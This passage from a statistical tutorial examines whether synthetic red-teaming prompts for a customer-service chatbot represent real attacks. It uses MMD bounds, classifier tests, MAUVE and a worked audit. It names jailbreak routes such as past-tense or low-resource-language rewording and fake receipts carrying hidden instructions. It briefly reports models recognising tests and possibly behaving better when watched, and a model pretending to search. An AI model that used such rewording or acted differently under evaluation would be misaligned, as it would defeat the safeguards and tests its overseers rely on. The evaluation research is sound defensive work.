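Suppose the company gets its certificate, and the certificate is correct: the MMD between its synthetic prompts and its attack traffic is below 0.12. Its managers still want to know whether the 12% attack success rate on synthetic prompts applies to real attackers. An inequality uses the MMD to limit how much the two success rates can differ, but it also contains a number that the company doesn't know.

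### From a distance to a success rate

Let s(x) be the probability that prompt x gets the harmful output it seeks from the chatbot. The attack success rate is the average of s over a distribution of prompts. If s belongs to the kernel's function space, the gap between its averages over real and synthetic prompts is again its inner product with the difference between the two mean embeddings, as *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) derives. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

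|E s(x) − E s(y)| ≤ ‖s‖ × MMD(P, Q)

where x is a random real attack and y a random synthetic prompt.

If the norm of s is 5, an MMD of 0.12 allows the two success rates to differ by up to 60 percentage points. The real rate could be 72% when the synthetic rate is 12%. To guarantee a gap of at most two points, the company would need an MMD below 0.004. Certifying that would take about 150,000 real attacks by the earlier rough calculation, even with unlimited synthetic prompts.

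The gap is this large only if s is proportional to the witness function, meaning that attacks succeed most where real attacks are most overrepresented relative to synthetic ones. If the synthetic prompts differ from real ones only in being too polite, and politeness doesn't affect success, the gap is zero. But attackers tend to reuse prompts that work, so real attacks probably cluster where the chatbot is weak.

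The norm of s matters as much as the MMD. In the red-teaming challenge described earlier, data-poisoning prompts succeeded 17.2% of the time and encoded or disguised ones 9.4%. Suppose the kernel equals 1 for two prompts of the same family and 0 otherwise, and all prompts in a family are equally likely to succeed. Subtracting a constant from s doesn't change the gap, so we can measure both rates from their midpoint, which gives a norm of only 0.055. If data poisoning makes up 80% of real attacks and 20% of synthetic ones, and encoded or disguised prompts make up the rest, the MMD is 0.85. The inequality then limits the gap to at most 4.7 percentage points, which is the actual gap between the overall success rates. This gap is much smaller than in the earlier example, despite the much larger MMD, because s varies so little between the two families.

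### Refusals that depend on wording

A chatbot's refusals may not be flat at all. In the kernel's function space, the value of a function at a prompt equals its inner product with a copy of the kernel centred on that prompt, as *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains. With a kernel that scores identical prompts as 1, it follows that

|s(a) − s(b)| ≤ ‖s‖ × √(2 − 2k(a, b))

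for any two prompts a and b. If the chatbot always refuses a and always complies with b, the left side is 1, which sets a minimum for the norm. The table gives this minimum for a Gaussian kernel.

| Distance between the prompts, in bandwidths | Similarity | Smallest possible norm | Gap that the inequality allows at an MMD of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 | At least 14 points |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.1 | At least 25 points |
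| 0.2 | 0.98 | 5.0 | At least 60 points |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 10 | Any gap |

A single pair of prompts is enough to make the norm this large, however rarely anyone sends them.

Language models do seem to respond differently to similar prompts. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may refuse a carefully optimised attack but comply when the same request is put in the past tense or translated into a language with little training data. A sentence embedding would probably place the past-tense version close to the original, because its meaning hardly changes. Kaur distinguishes between refusing particular formulations and avoiding the harm however someone asks for it. A chatbot that has learned only to refuse particular formulations will have a success function with many sharp changes.

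The company can't solve this problem by testing more prompts, because each pair it tests can only raise the lower limit on the norm. An untested pair may differ more sharply, so any upper limit is an assumption about the chatbot.

The success function may also lie outside the kernel's space, in which case the inequality doesn't apply. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) is about regression, but its objection concerns the functions in this same space. Using the Gaussian kernel amounts to assuming that a function's values near any one point determine it everywhere, which the paper calls "rarely, if ever, true". For the company, that assumption would mean that the chatbot's replies to slight variations of one refund request determine its replies to requests for malware.

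There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so if their embeddings all differ, some function in the space matches the chatbot's success rate on every one. But its norm could be enormous. A figure from Karvonen and Oates for 21 evenly spaced points on a line half a bandwidth long implies that some pattern of success rates at those points needs a norm of more than 100 billion. The norm needed should be less extreme for embeddings spread over many dimensions.

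Karvonen and Oates recommend less smooth kernels from the Matérn family, which includes the Laplace kernel. With the Laplace kernel, a switch from refusal to compliance over a tenth of a bandwidth requires a norm of only 2.3 instead of 10. But the functions in its space are still continuous, so none of them has a true jump.

A weaker inequality covers functions outside the space. *Positively Weighted Kernel Quadrature via Subsampling* (2021) replaces the function with an approximation g from inside the space. For two probability distributions, this gives

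gap ≤ 2 × (largest error of g) + ‖g‖ × MMD

If s jumps from 0 to 1, any continuous g is wrong by at least one half on one side of the jump, so the first term is at least 100 percentage points. The company could replace the largest error with the average error over each set of prompts, which would be small if few prompts lay near a jump. But an attacker who keeps rewording a refused prompt until it works will often end up with a prompt just past a jump.

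### Harm concentrated on prompts that are rare in the test

Kaur warns that a clean test result puts no limit on harm in deployment. The warning relies on an extreme case in which the chatbot fails only on prompts in some region A, which contains almost none of the test distribution and almost all of the real one.

For example, let A be the requests in the past tense, and suppose the chatbot complies with all of these and refuses everything else. Suppose also that one synthetic prompt in 10,000 is in the past tense, but 95% of real attacks are. There is a 61% chance that none of the company's 5,000 synthetic prompts is in A, so the company would probably see no successful attacks in its tests, even though 95% of real attacks would succeed.

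An MMD test may not reveal the problem. If changing the tense moves a prompt's embedding by a tenth of a bandwidth, and the prompts otherwise match, the MMD is at most 0.095. The company could then correctly certify that its prompts are within an MMD of 0.12 of real attacks.

To exclude such cases, the company has to assume at least that the prompts on which the chatbot fails are not much more common among real attacks than among synthetic ones. Since the company doesn't know in advance which prompts these are, the assumption has to cover every set of prompts on which the chatbot might fail.

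A limit on the norm, combined with a small MMD, would do this. With a norm of at most 5, two prompts a tenth of a bandwidth apart could differ in success rate by at most 50 points, so the chatbot in the example couldn't exist. Even then, the guarantee would only be as tight as the product of the norm limit and the MMD.

Alternatively, the company could assume that no kind of prompt is more than, say, ten times as common among real attacks as among synthetic ones. The real harm rate would then be at most ten times the synthetic rate, however abruptly the chatbot's behaviour changed. By Kaur's calculation, 520 independent prompts without a harmful reply put the harm rate on the test distribution below 0.57% with 95% confidence, so the limit for real attacks would be 5.7%. However, the company can't confirm the assumption from the data, because it has to hold even for kinds of prompt too rare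 to appear in either sample. It fails for any multiple if the generator never writes one family of real attacks.

### Different prompts with the same success rate

The inequality gives only an upper bound on the gap, so a large MMD doesn't imply a large gap. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that synthetic prompts are useless.

Sheahan and Carroll found that tests for misbehaviour in general ranked models similarly whether they used real or synthetic prompts. They gave 15 models from four companies 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and had another model judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of these models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic multi-turn conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

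The prompts were very different. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly measure the models' general quality, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious failures. Synthetic prompts could also rank models correctly while getting their failure rates wrong, for example by tripling every model's rate. A correct ranking might be enough for a company choosing between two versions of its chatbot, but not for one that wants to tell its customers how often attacks succeed.

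### Training on one source and meeting another

When the company uses synthetic prompts to train a filter, the question is whether the filter also catches attacks from a source it has never seen. Fomin's detectors, which did worse on sources left out of their training, show how much this can vary. They were simple linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and the 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, each dataset in turn was the test set for a detector trained on the rest. (Two similar datasets counted as one.)

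With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation, which includes every source in both the training and test data, gave an AUC of 0.996. Leaving whole datasets out of training reduced it to 0.912.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a detector can label their prompts correctly by recognising the source. But this may not explain the whole gap. On five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when Fomin left the dataset out of training. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets hardly changed the AUC, and Fomin doesn't claim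 that those features cause the gap.

Although the datasets were easy to tell apart, the drop in accuracy varied widely, from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. When trained without the benchmark it was tested on, the detector caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, even though both are benchmarks of harmful requests. Results also depended on which model's activations the detector used. On one set of prompt injections absent from training, it caught 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and none with a small Qwen model. So the company can't infer from a two-sample test how much accuracy its filter will lose on real attacks.

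Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues study adversarial training, in which a model learns to refuse attacks on itself, and state a condition under which training on generated prompts is nearly as good as training on real ones. Their theorem assumes that the generator's distribution of prompts for a given harmful reply is close, on average, to the true one in total variation. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. If it averages at most ε and the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, the expected loss on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the expected loss on real ones. With a loss between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, the two differ by at most 0.10.

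The theorem holds however abruptly the model's behaviour changes, because total variation accounts for every possible set of prompts. But an MMD test can't verify the theorem's assumption that total variation is small. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016) note in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* that distributions close in total variation are also close in MMD, but distributions close in MMD can be far apart in total variation. In the past-tense example, the MMD is below 0.1 but the total variation is about 0.95.

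Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues assume that their synthetic prompts match real attacks, but don't test this. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts with a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt from a given reply, and trained on the 16 that worked best. Selecting prompts this way changes their distribution, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

Selecting the most effective prompts helped, though. At equal helpfulness, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts resisted 78% of attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 least effective. A training set can therefore be better because it doesn't represent the generator's overall output.

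The choice of test attacks also matters, because most of the improvement in these experiments was on attacks from the diffusion method that had produced the training prompts. Against new prompts from that method, the attack success rate on Llama3-8B was 32% with the new training and 88% with a standard form of adversarial training. Against GCG, which optimises a string of characters, it was 8% with the new training and 4% with the standard one.

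### Measuring success on real attacks

The company can avoid most of these assumptions by sending its 500 logged attacks to the chatbot and counting how many succeed. If 60 succeed, the success rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 15%. An MMD test on the same 500 attacks could not rule out a gap of 60 points, because a guarantee about every function in a large class needs far more data than an estimate of one average.

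If the attacks came from 20 campaigns and carried only as much information as 147 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 7% to 17%. The check also requires attacks that nobody used to train the filter or repair the chatbot. It doesn't need a generator, but it still needs a representative sample, so a biased log will give a biased estimate.

The chatbot must also run under realistic conditions. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, but one kind of misbehaviour, using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was still 21 times as common in deployment as they had predicted. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay environment and the real one, not to changes in what users wrote. The company's replay should include the same hidden instructions, tools and customer records as the live service, using copies of any records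 that an attack could damage.

Replaying real prompts also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from production. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the production rate. If the chatbot behaves better when it detects a test, synthetic and real prompts have different success functions, and no measure of distance between the prompts can correct for that. The conventional tests were mostly coding tasks, exam questions and staged scenarios, so the figures for synthetic attack prompts could be quite different.

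Replaying a fixed log can't show how attackers would respond to the chatbot's replies. If a new version refuses the logged prompt, a real attacker might try another, so a replay may underestimate how often persistent attackers succeed.

### Using synthetic prompts to extend the result

Synthetic prompts can make the estimate more precise if the company corrects their proportions. Importance weighting gives each synthetic prompt a weight equal to its probability among real attacks divided by its probability under the generator. In practice, the company would calculate a weight for each family of attacks by dividing the family's share of real attacks by its share of synthetic prompts.

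In the earlier example, 80% of the synthetic prompts are encoded or disguised and 20% are data poisoning, while the real shares are the reverse. Weighting the encoded or disguised prompts by 0.25 and the data-poisoning prompts by 4 changes the overall success rate from 11.0% to the correct 15.6%. However, the 5,000 weighted prompts are only about as informative as 1,500 prompts in the right proportions, because the 1,000 data-poisoning prompts now carry 80% of the total weight.

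The company would estimate the real shares from its log. With 500 attacks, an estimated share of 80% is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, but this changes the overall success rate by less than 0.3 points because the two families' success rates are fairly similar. The synthetic prompts add about two points of uncertainty. Weighting therefore gives a more precise estimate than calculating the rate directly from the 500 attacks, which is uncertain by about three points.

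This works only if synthetic prompts succeed as often as real ones from the same family. Suppose the log contains 40 disguised attacks, of which eight succeed. The true success rate for that family could be from about 10% to 35%. A 21% success rate on 1,000 synthetic disguised prompts would be compatible with that result, but so would a 30% rate. Testing more synthetic prompts can't settle whether the real and synthetic rates agree, because the uncertainty comes from having only 40 real attacks.

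Finer categories make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer real attacks in each. Instead of defining categories, the company could train a classifier to tell real prompts from synthetic ones and convert its probabilities into weights for the synthetic prompts. But if the two sets are easy to tell apart, a few synthetic prompts will receive nearly all the weight.

Weighting also doesn't always fix a filter trained on the wrong sources. Fomin tried giving small datasets more weight and balancing the kinds of attack, and average accuracy on datasets left out of training fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Fomin didn't choose these weights to match the dataset left out, so the experiment is only a weak test of importance weighting.

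Deliberately overrepresenting a rare family of attacks can be useful. If a dangerous family makes up 0.2% of attacks, a representative set of 5,000 prompts would contain about ten prompts from it. The company could instead generate 1,000, measure their success rate precisely, and multiply it by 0.002 in the overall estimate. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar method for rare failures, in which developers oversample conversations likely to cause misbehaviour and correct for the resulting bias.

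Weighting cannot correct for a family of attacks that the generator never produces, because there are no results to weight. If that family makes up 10% of logged attacks, and the others succeed 12% of the time, the overall success rate could be between 10.8% and 20.8%. The company can narrow the range by replaying the logged attacks from that family, or by writing new ones modelled on them.

If the family is also absent from the log, the company can't even calculate the range. With 500 independent and representative attacks, any one unseen family probably makes up less than 0.6% of the traffic, but there may be many such families, and attackers may adopt one of them next month. Williams and colleagues warn that oversampling won't find failures that old conversations don't provoke, such as those that arise when a model gains new abilities. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world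 usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and proposes looking for them in users' responses. The company would have to keep reading its logs after release and add each new family to its generator.

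## Which other comparisons should accompany an MMD test, and what should be reported?

Very different faults in a generator can produce the same MMD. Suppose a generator is perfect except for its handling of one family of attacks, and the family's MMD from everything else is 0.71, as in the earlier calculations. With unlimited data, four measures would give these results for three different faults:

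| Fault | MMD | Accuracy of the best classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a family that makes up 10% of real attacks | 0.07 | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| Adds a family that no attacker uses, as 10% of its output | 0.07 | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Writes a family 20% of the time instead of 10% | 0.07 | 55% | 100% | 100% |

The classifier labels prompts as real or synthetic, using a set that is half real and half synthetic. Precision is the share of the generator's output that real attackers might send, and recall is the share of real attacks that the generator might write. Together, precision and recall can distinguish the first two faults from each other, which MMD cannot do, but they do not detect the third.

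### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

If the synthetic prompts have the same distribution as the real ones, no classifier can beat guessing on prompts it hasn't seen. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) turn this into a test. They label the two samples, shuffle them together, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. Under the null hypothesis, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n), where n is the number of test prompts.

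The company should use equal numbers of real and synthetic prompts, because with 500 real and 5,000 synthetic prompts, a classifier that always answers "synthetic" is right 91% of the time. If the company uses 500 of each and trains on half of them, it can test on the other 500 and reject the hypothesis that the two sets match if accuracy exceeds 53.7%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, even the best possible classifier would detect the missing 10% family only about 72% of the time. Under the earlier assumptions, an MMD test on all 1,000 prompts would almost never miss it.

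A classifier test loses some power because it sets data aside for training, and some because it counts only right and wrong answers. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) studied normal distributions that differ only in their means in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*. The classifier test's power grew with sample size at the best possible rate, but their formulas imply that it needs about 2.5 times as much data as the best test when the differences are small.

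A classifier test can still have more power than an MMD test when the kernel is poorly suited to the data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used both to distinguish conference papers in one research field from those in another. A test using a small neural network had 100% power for all five pairs of fields, while the standard MMD test's power ranged from 88% to 100%.

A classifier test may find no difference between two sources only because the classifier is bad. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) reduces this problem by using the classifier's scores instead of its yes-or-no answers. It ranks the score of each test item from one source among the scores of fresh items from the other. If the sources are identical, the ranks are spread evenly, however poor the classifier is. In the paper's example with two overlapping bell curves, moving the classifier's cut-off away from its best position quickly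 ruined the accuracy test but did not affect the ranking test. Rotating the classifier's boundary until the scores contained no information about the difference reduced the ranking test's power to 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

The more powerful version needs a new comparison batch for every test item, and 500 real attacks are too few to supply them. But the company can reverse the roles and rank each real attack among a new batch of generated prompts, which cost almost nothing to produce.

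Accuracy is also easy to explain to managers. A classifier that is right 70% of the time on balanced data implies a total variation distance of at least 0.4, apart from sampling error, but low accuracy doesn't imply that the distance is small. High accuracy may also have a trivial cause, such as a full stop at the end of every synthetic prompt. Fomin's classifier, which could identify the dataset a prompt came from, shows how readily a model learns such differences. The company should standardise formatting that doesn't affect an attack and then check which features the classifier used.

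### Unrealistic prompts and missing ones

To estimate precision, analysts usually draw a ball around each real prompt's embedding, reaching to its k-th nearest real neighbour, and count the synthetic prompts that fall inside at least one ball. For recall, they draw the balls around the synthetic prompts and count the real ones inside. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) applied this method to text in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* and found that models tuned as chat assistants had higher precision and lower recall than their base models. A company that generates attacks with a chat model might therefore expect plausible prompts with too little variety.

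The estimates stabilised only at about 3,000 texts per side, far more than the company's log contains. The balls are also too crude to detect some obvious differences. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) drew two visibly different pentagons of points that get perfect precision and recall. They also added increasing noise to 5,000 photographs until the damage was obvious, and both scores stayed at 1.00. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall* (2023) shows that, in embeddings with many dimensions, two generators equally far from the real data can get very different scores.

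The scores have sometimes ranked text models in the wrong order. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, found that precision fell as GPT-2 models grew, which would rank the smallest model's text as the most human-like. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of such measures through 14 simple checks, and every measure failed many.

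Precision and recall would ignore proportions even if they were estimated perfectly. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) notes that both scores can equal 1 for entirely different distributions, as long as the same items are possible under each.

Vashist and colleagues recommend instead computing the average distance from each generated item to the nearest real one, and the average distance from each real item to the nearest generated one. In their noise experiment, the first average rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0. The company can also read the logged attacks that are farthest from any synthetic prompt, since these are the most likely gaps in the synthetic set. It should keep the number of synthetic prompts fixed when it compares generators, because a larger batch will contain closer matches by chance. As with MMD, the real attacks in this comparison must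 not have been used to build the generator.

### Comparing clusters of text with MAUVE

MAUVE scores how closely generated text matches human text. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, embed both sets of texts, cluster them together, and calculate the share of each set that falls in each cluster. They then mix the two resulting distributions in varying proportions and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each distribution from each mixture. They transform the divergences to lie between 0 and 1 and plot them against each other. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a score of 1 means that the two sets have identical cluster shares.

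The area under the curve combines two divergences, one reflecting unrealistic text and the other missing text. Exchanging the real and synthetic sets mirrors the curve but leaves the area unchanged, so the first two faults in the opening table would get the same score. Le Bronnec and colleagues showed this with news articles: MAUVE scores were almost identical when one of two topics was left out and when two extra topics were added, but precision and recall distinguished the two cases.

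MAUVE's clusters matter more than its divergence curve. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) found in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* that simpler divergences computed on the same clusters agreed with human judgements about as well as MAUVE's curve did. But MAUVE does not measure differences within a cluster. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" from human text barely changed the score, so MAUVE may also miss an attack that depends on small changes in spelling or punctuation.

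Pillutla, Liu and colleagues recommend computing MAUVE on at least 1,000 texts per side, each preferably 512 tokens or longer, and warn that smaller samples make the score too favourable. They also advise using the score to compare generators, not as an absolute grade. With 500 attacks, many a sentence long, the company would learn little from MAUVE that a table of attack types wouldn't show.

### Asking which generator is closer

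The company may not be able to certify that a generator is close to real attacks, but it can often tell whether a new version is closer than the old one. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, provide a test for this. Its null hypothesis is that the old generator is at least as close as the new one:

MMD(P, old) ≤ MMD(P, new)

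The test statistic is

z = (estimated MMD²(P, old) − estimated MMD²(P, new)) / standard error

and a test at the 0.05 level rejects when z exceeds 1.645. Both estimates use the same logged attacks, so their errors are correlated, and the standard error allows for this. In simulations, splitting the real sample between the two comparisons gave less power.

Sharing the log also helps because the average similarity between pairs of logged attacks appears in both estimates and cancels in the difference. In an ordinary MMD test, those pairs cause the noise that extra synthetic prompts can't remove. With many synthetic prompts, the relative test mainly has to estimate how much more each logged attack resembles one generator's output than the other's, averaged over the log.

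Suppose the old generator never writes a family of attacks that makes up 1% of the traffic, and the new one writes it half as often as it should. By a rough calculation with the earlier assumptions and unlimited synthetic prompts, about 1,100 real attacks would give 80% power to detect the improvement. Certifying that no such family was missing took about 48,000. With the company's 500 real attacks, the family would have to make up about 2% of the traffic for the same power, or about 4% if the company generated only 5,000 prompts with each version.

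A relative test can also avoid rejecting samples over differences that don't matter. Ribero and colleagues studied machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a model. The ordinary MMD test rejected even models properly retrained without those examples, because harmless changes in the training procedure altered the results. The relative test checked whether each model was closer to the original than to a properly retrained one, and it never rejected the valid models.

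The closer generator may still be far from real attacks. The test assumes that neither generator matches the traffic exactly, which is safe here. A biased log can make the wrong generator appear closer.

### Reading the witness function prompt by prompt

Once a test has rejected the null hypothesis, the company can use the witness function to find out why. It should estimate the function from one part of the prompts and apply it to another, so that no prompt counts its similarity to itself. The results might look like this:

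| Prompt | Source | Average similarity to real attacks | Average similarity to synthetic prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake refund receipt with a hidden instruction | Log | 0.47 | 0.38 | +0.09 |
| Very polite request for another customer's orders | Generator | 0.41 | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| Blunt request for another customer's orders | Log | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Request written as musical notation | Log | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

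The generator seems to write too few fake receipts and too many polite requests. A high value doesn't prove that a type is missing, so an engineer should count the fake receipts in the synthetic prompts. Shuffling the labels a few hundred times and recording the most extreme values also shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

The musical prompt scores zero because it resembles nothing in either set, although the generator has probably never written anything like it. The witness function is poor at finding rare attacks because its value depends on how common a type is. If the generator omits two equally distinctive families, one with 1% of the traffic and one with 10%, the witness value for the rarer family is only a tenth as large. Measuring the distance to the nearest synthetic prompt would pick out the musical attack.

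Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest reading a classifier's predictions in the same way. A good classifier gives a probability near 1 of being real to any type of prompt that only real attackers use, however rare. But it must first learn to recognise that type, and five examples may not be enough.

### Testing within attack categories

A generator can write the right share of impersonation attempts but write them badly. To check for this, the company can have analysts sort the prompts into categories without knowing which are real, compare the shares, and then run a separate MMD test in each category. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) offers a classifier test for sets that differ in a background variable, which need not be categorical. The test reweights one sample so that this difference alone can't raise the classifier's expected accuracy above one half.

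With eight independent tests at the 0.05 level, one per category, a perfect generator would fail at least one 34% of the time. Holm's method keeps this overall rate to at most 5%. The company sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The company also needs enough shuffles for p-values to reach these stricter thresholds. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so no test could reject if there were more than 50 categories.

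Tests on small categories have low power. In a category with 40 logged attacks, a missing variant would have to make up about 15% of the category for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it under the earlier assumptions. The required share is probably higher, because attacks of the same kind resemble one another.

The correction applies only to tests for differences. To claim that every category is within its margin, the company can run each equivalence test at the 0.05 level without a correction, because the claim requires every test to pass.

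### One audit from start to finish

The company first defines the attacks it wants to describe as those typed into its public chat window from January to June. Its staff found the 500 attacks by investigating complaints and suspicious replies, so the results will apply to attacks found that way. To see which attacks this method misses, staff also read 10,000 random prompts and separately report the few attacks they find.

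Next, the engineers remove near-copies from both sets by the same rule, leaving 400 distinct attacks and 4,200 synthetic prompts. They keep a count of the copies because the audit now describes distinct attacks, not how often people sent each one. They then split the attacks into 200 for development and 200 in reserve, keeping related attacks together.

Before running any test, they record the embedding, the kernel and its bandwidth, and name the MMD test as the main one. They also record that they won't claim equivalence, because the managers' tolerance of two percentage points in the success rate would require an equivalence margin of about 0.014, and the smallest usable margin with 200 reserved attacks is about 0.11.

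On the development attacks, the MMD test gives a p-value of 0.001. The witness function points to fake receipts, which make up 24 of the 200 attacks (12%) and none of the synthetic prompts. It also shows that the synthetic prompts are too polite. The engineers revise the generator's instructions, generate a new set, and repeat the comparison on the development attacks until fake receipts appear in about the right proportion. These repeated tests help the engineers improve the generator but provide no evidence for the final report.

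The engineers then freeze the generator, produce another 4,200 distinct prompts and open the reserve. The MMD test gives a p-value of 0.21. With this many prompts, it had 80% power to detect a missing family only if the family made up at least about 6% of the attacks. The relative test indicates that the new generator is closer to the real attacks than the old one, with a p-value of 0.01. A classifier trained on the development attacks has an AUC of 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.57. Finally, the company replays the 200 reserved attacks against a copy of the chatbot, and 24 succeed.

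If the MMD test had rejected and the engineers had revised the generator again, they would have needed newly collected attacks for the next final test.

### What to report

A reader who wants to check the company's conclusion needs to know:

- which attacks the audit covers, over what period, and how staff found them
- how many prompts there were before and after removing copies, and how the company split them
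- the generator version, embedding, kernel formula and bandwidth, and when the company fixed them
- the estimated MMD, the p-value, the number of shuffles, and the smallest missing family the test could reliably detect
- the equivalence margin and the reason for it, or a statement that the company didn't test equivalence
- every other test on the reserved attacks, including those with unwelcome results
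- which attack types were missing or too common, and what the engineers changed
- the success rate on reserved real attacks, with its confidence interval

The evidence from this audit would support the following conclusion:

> The company compared 4,200 synthetic prompts with 200 distinct real attacks that staff had found between January and June and had not used to build the generator. An MMD test detected no difference (p = 0.21), but it could easily have missed a family making up less than 6% of such attacks. The revised generator's prompts were closer to these attacks than the previous version's were (p = 0.01). The company did not test equivalence. Of the 200 real attacks, 24 succeeded (12%, 95% confidence interval 8% to 17%).

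This one claims too much:

> An MMD test (p = 0.21) certified that the synthetic prompts represent real-world attacks, so the success rate measured on them will hold in deployment.

It treats a failure to detect a difference as proof that the synthetic and real attacks match. "Real-world attacks" also includes attacks that staff never found and those that attackers have invented since June. The 200 attacks the company replayed are better evidence of the success rate.
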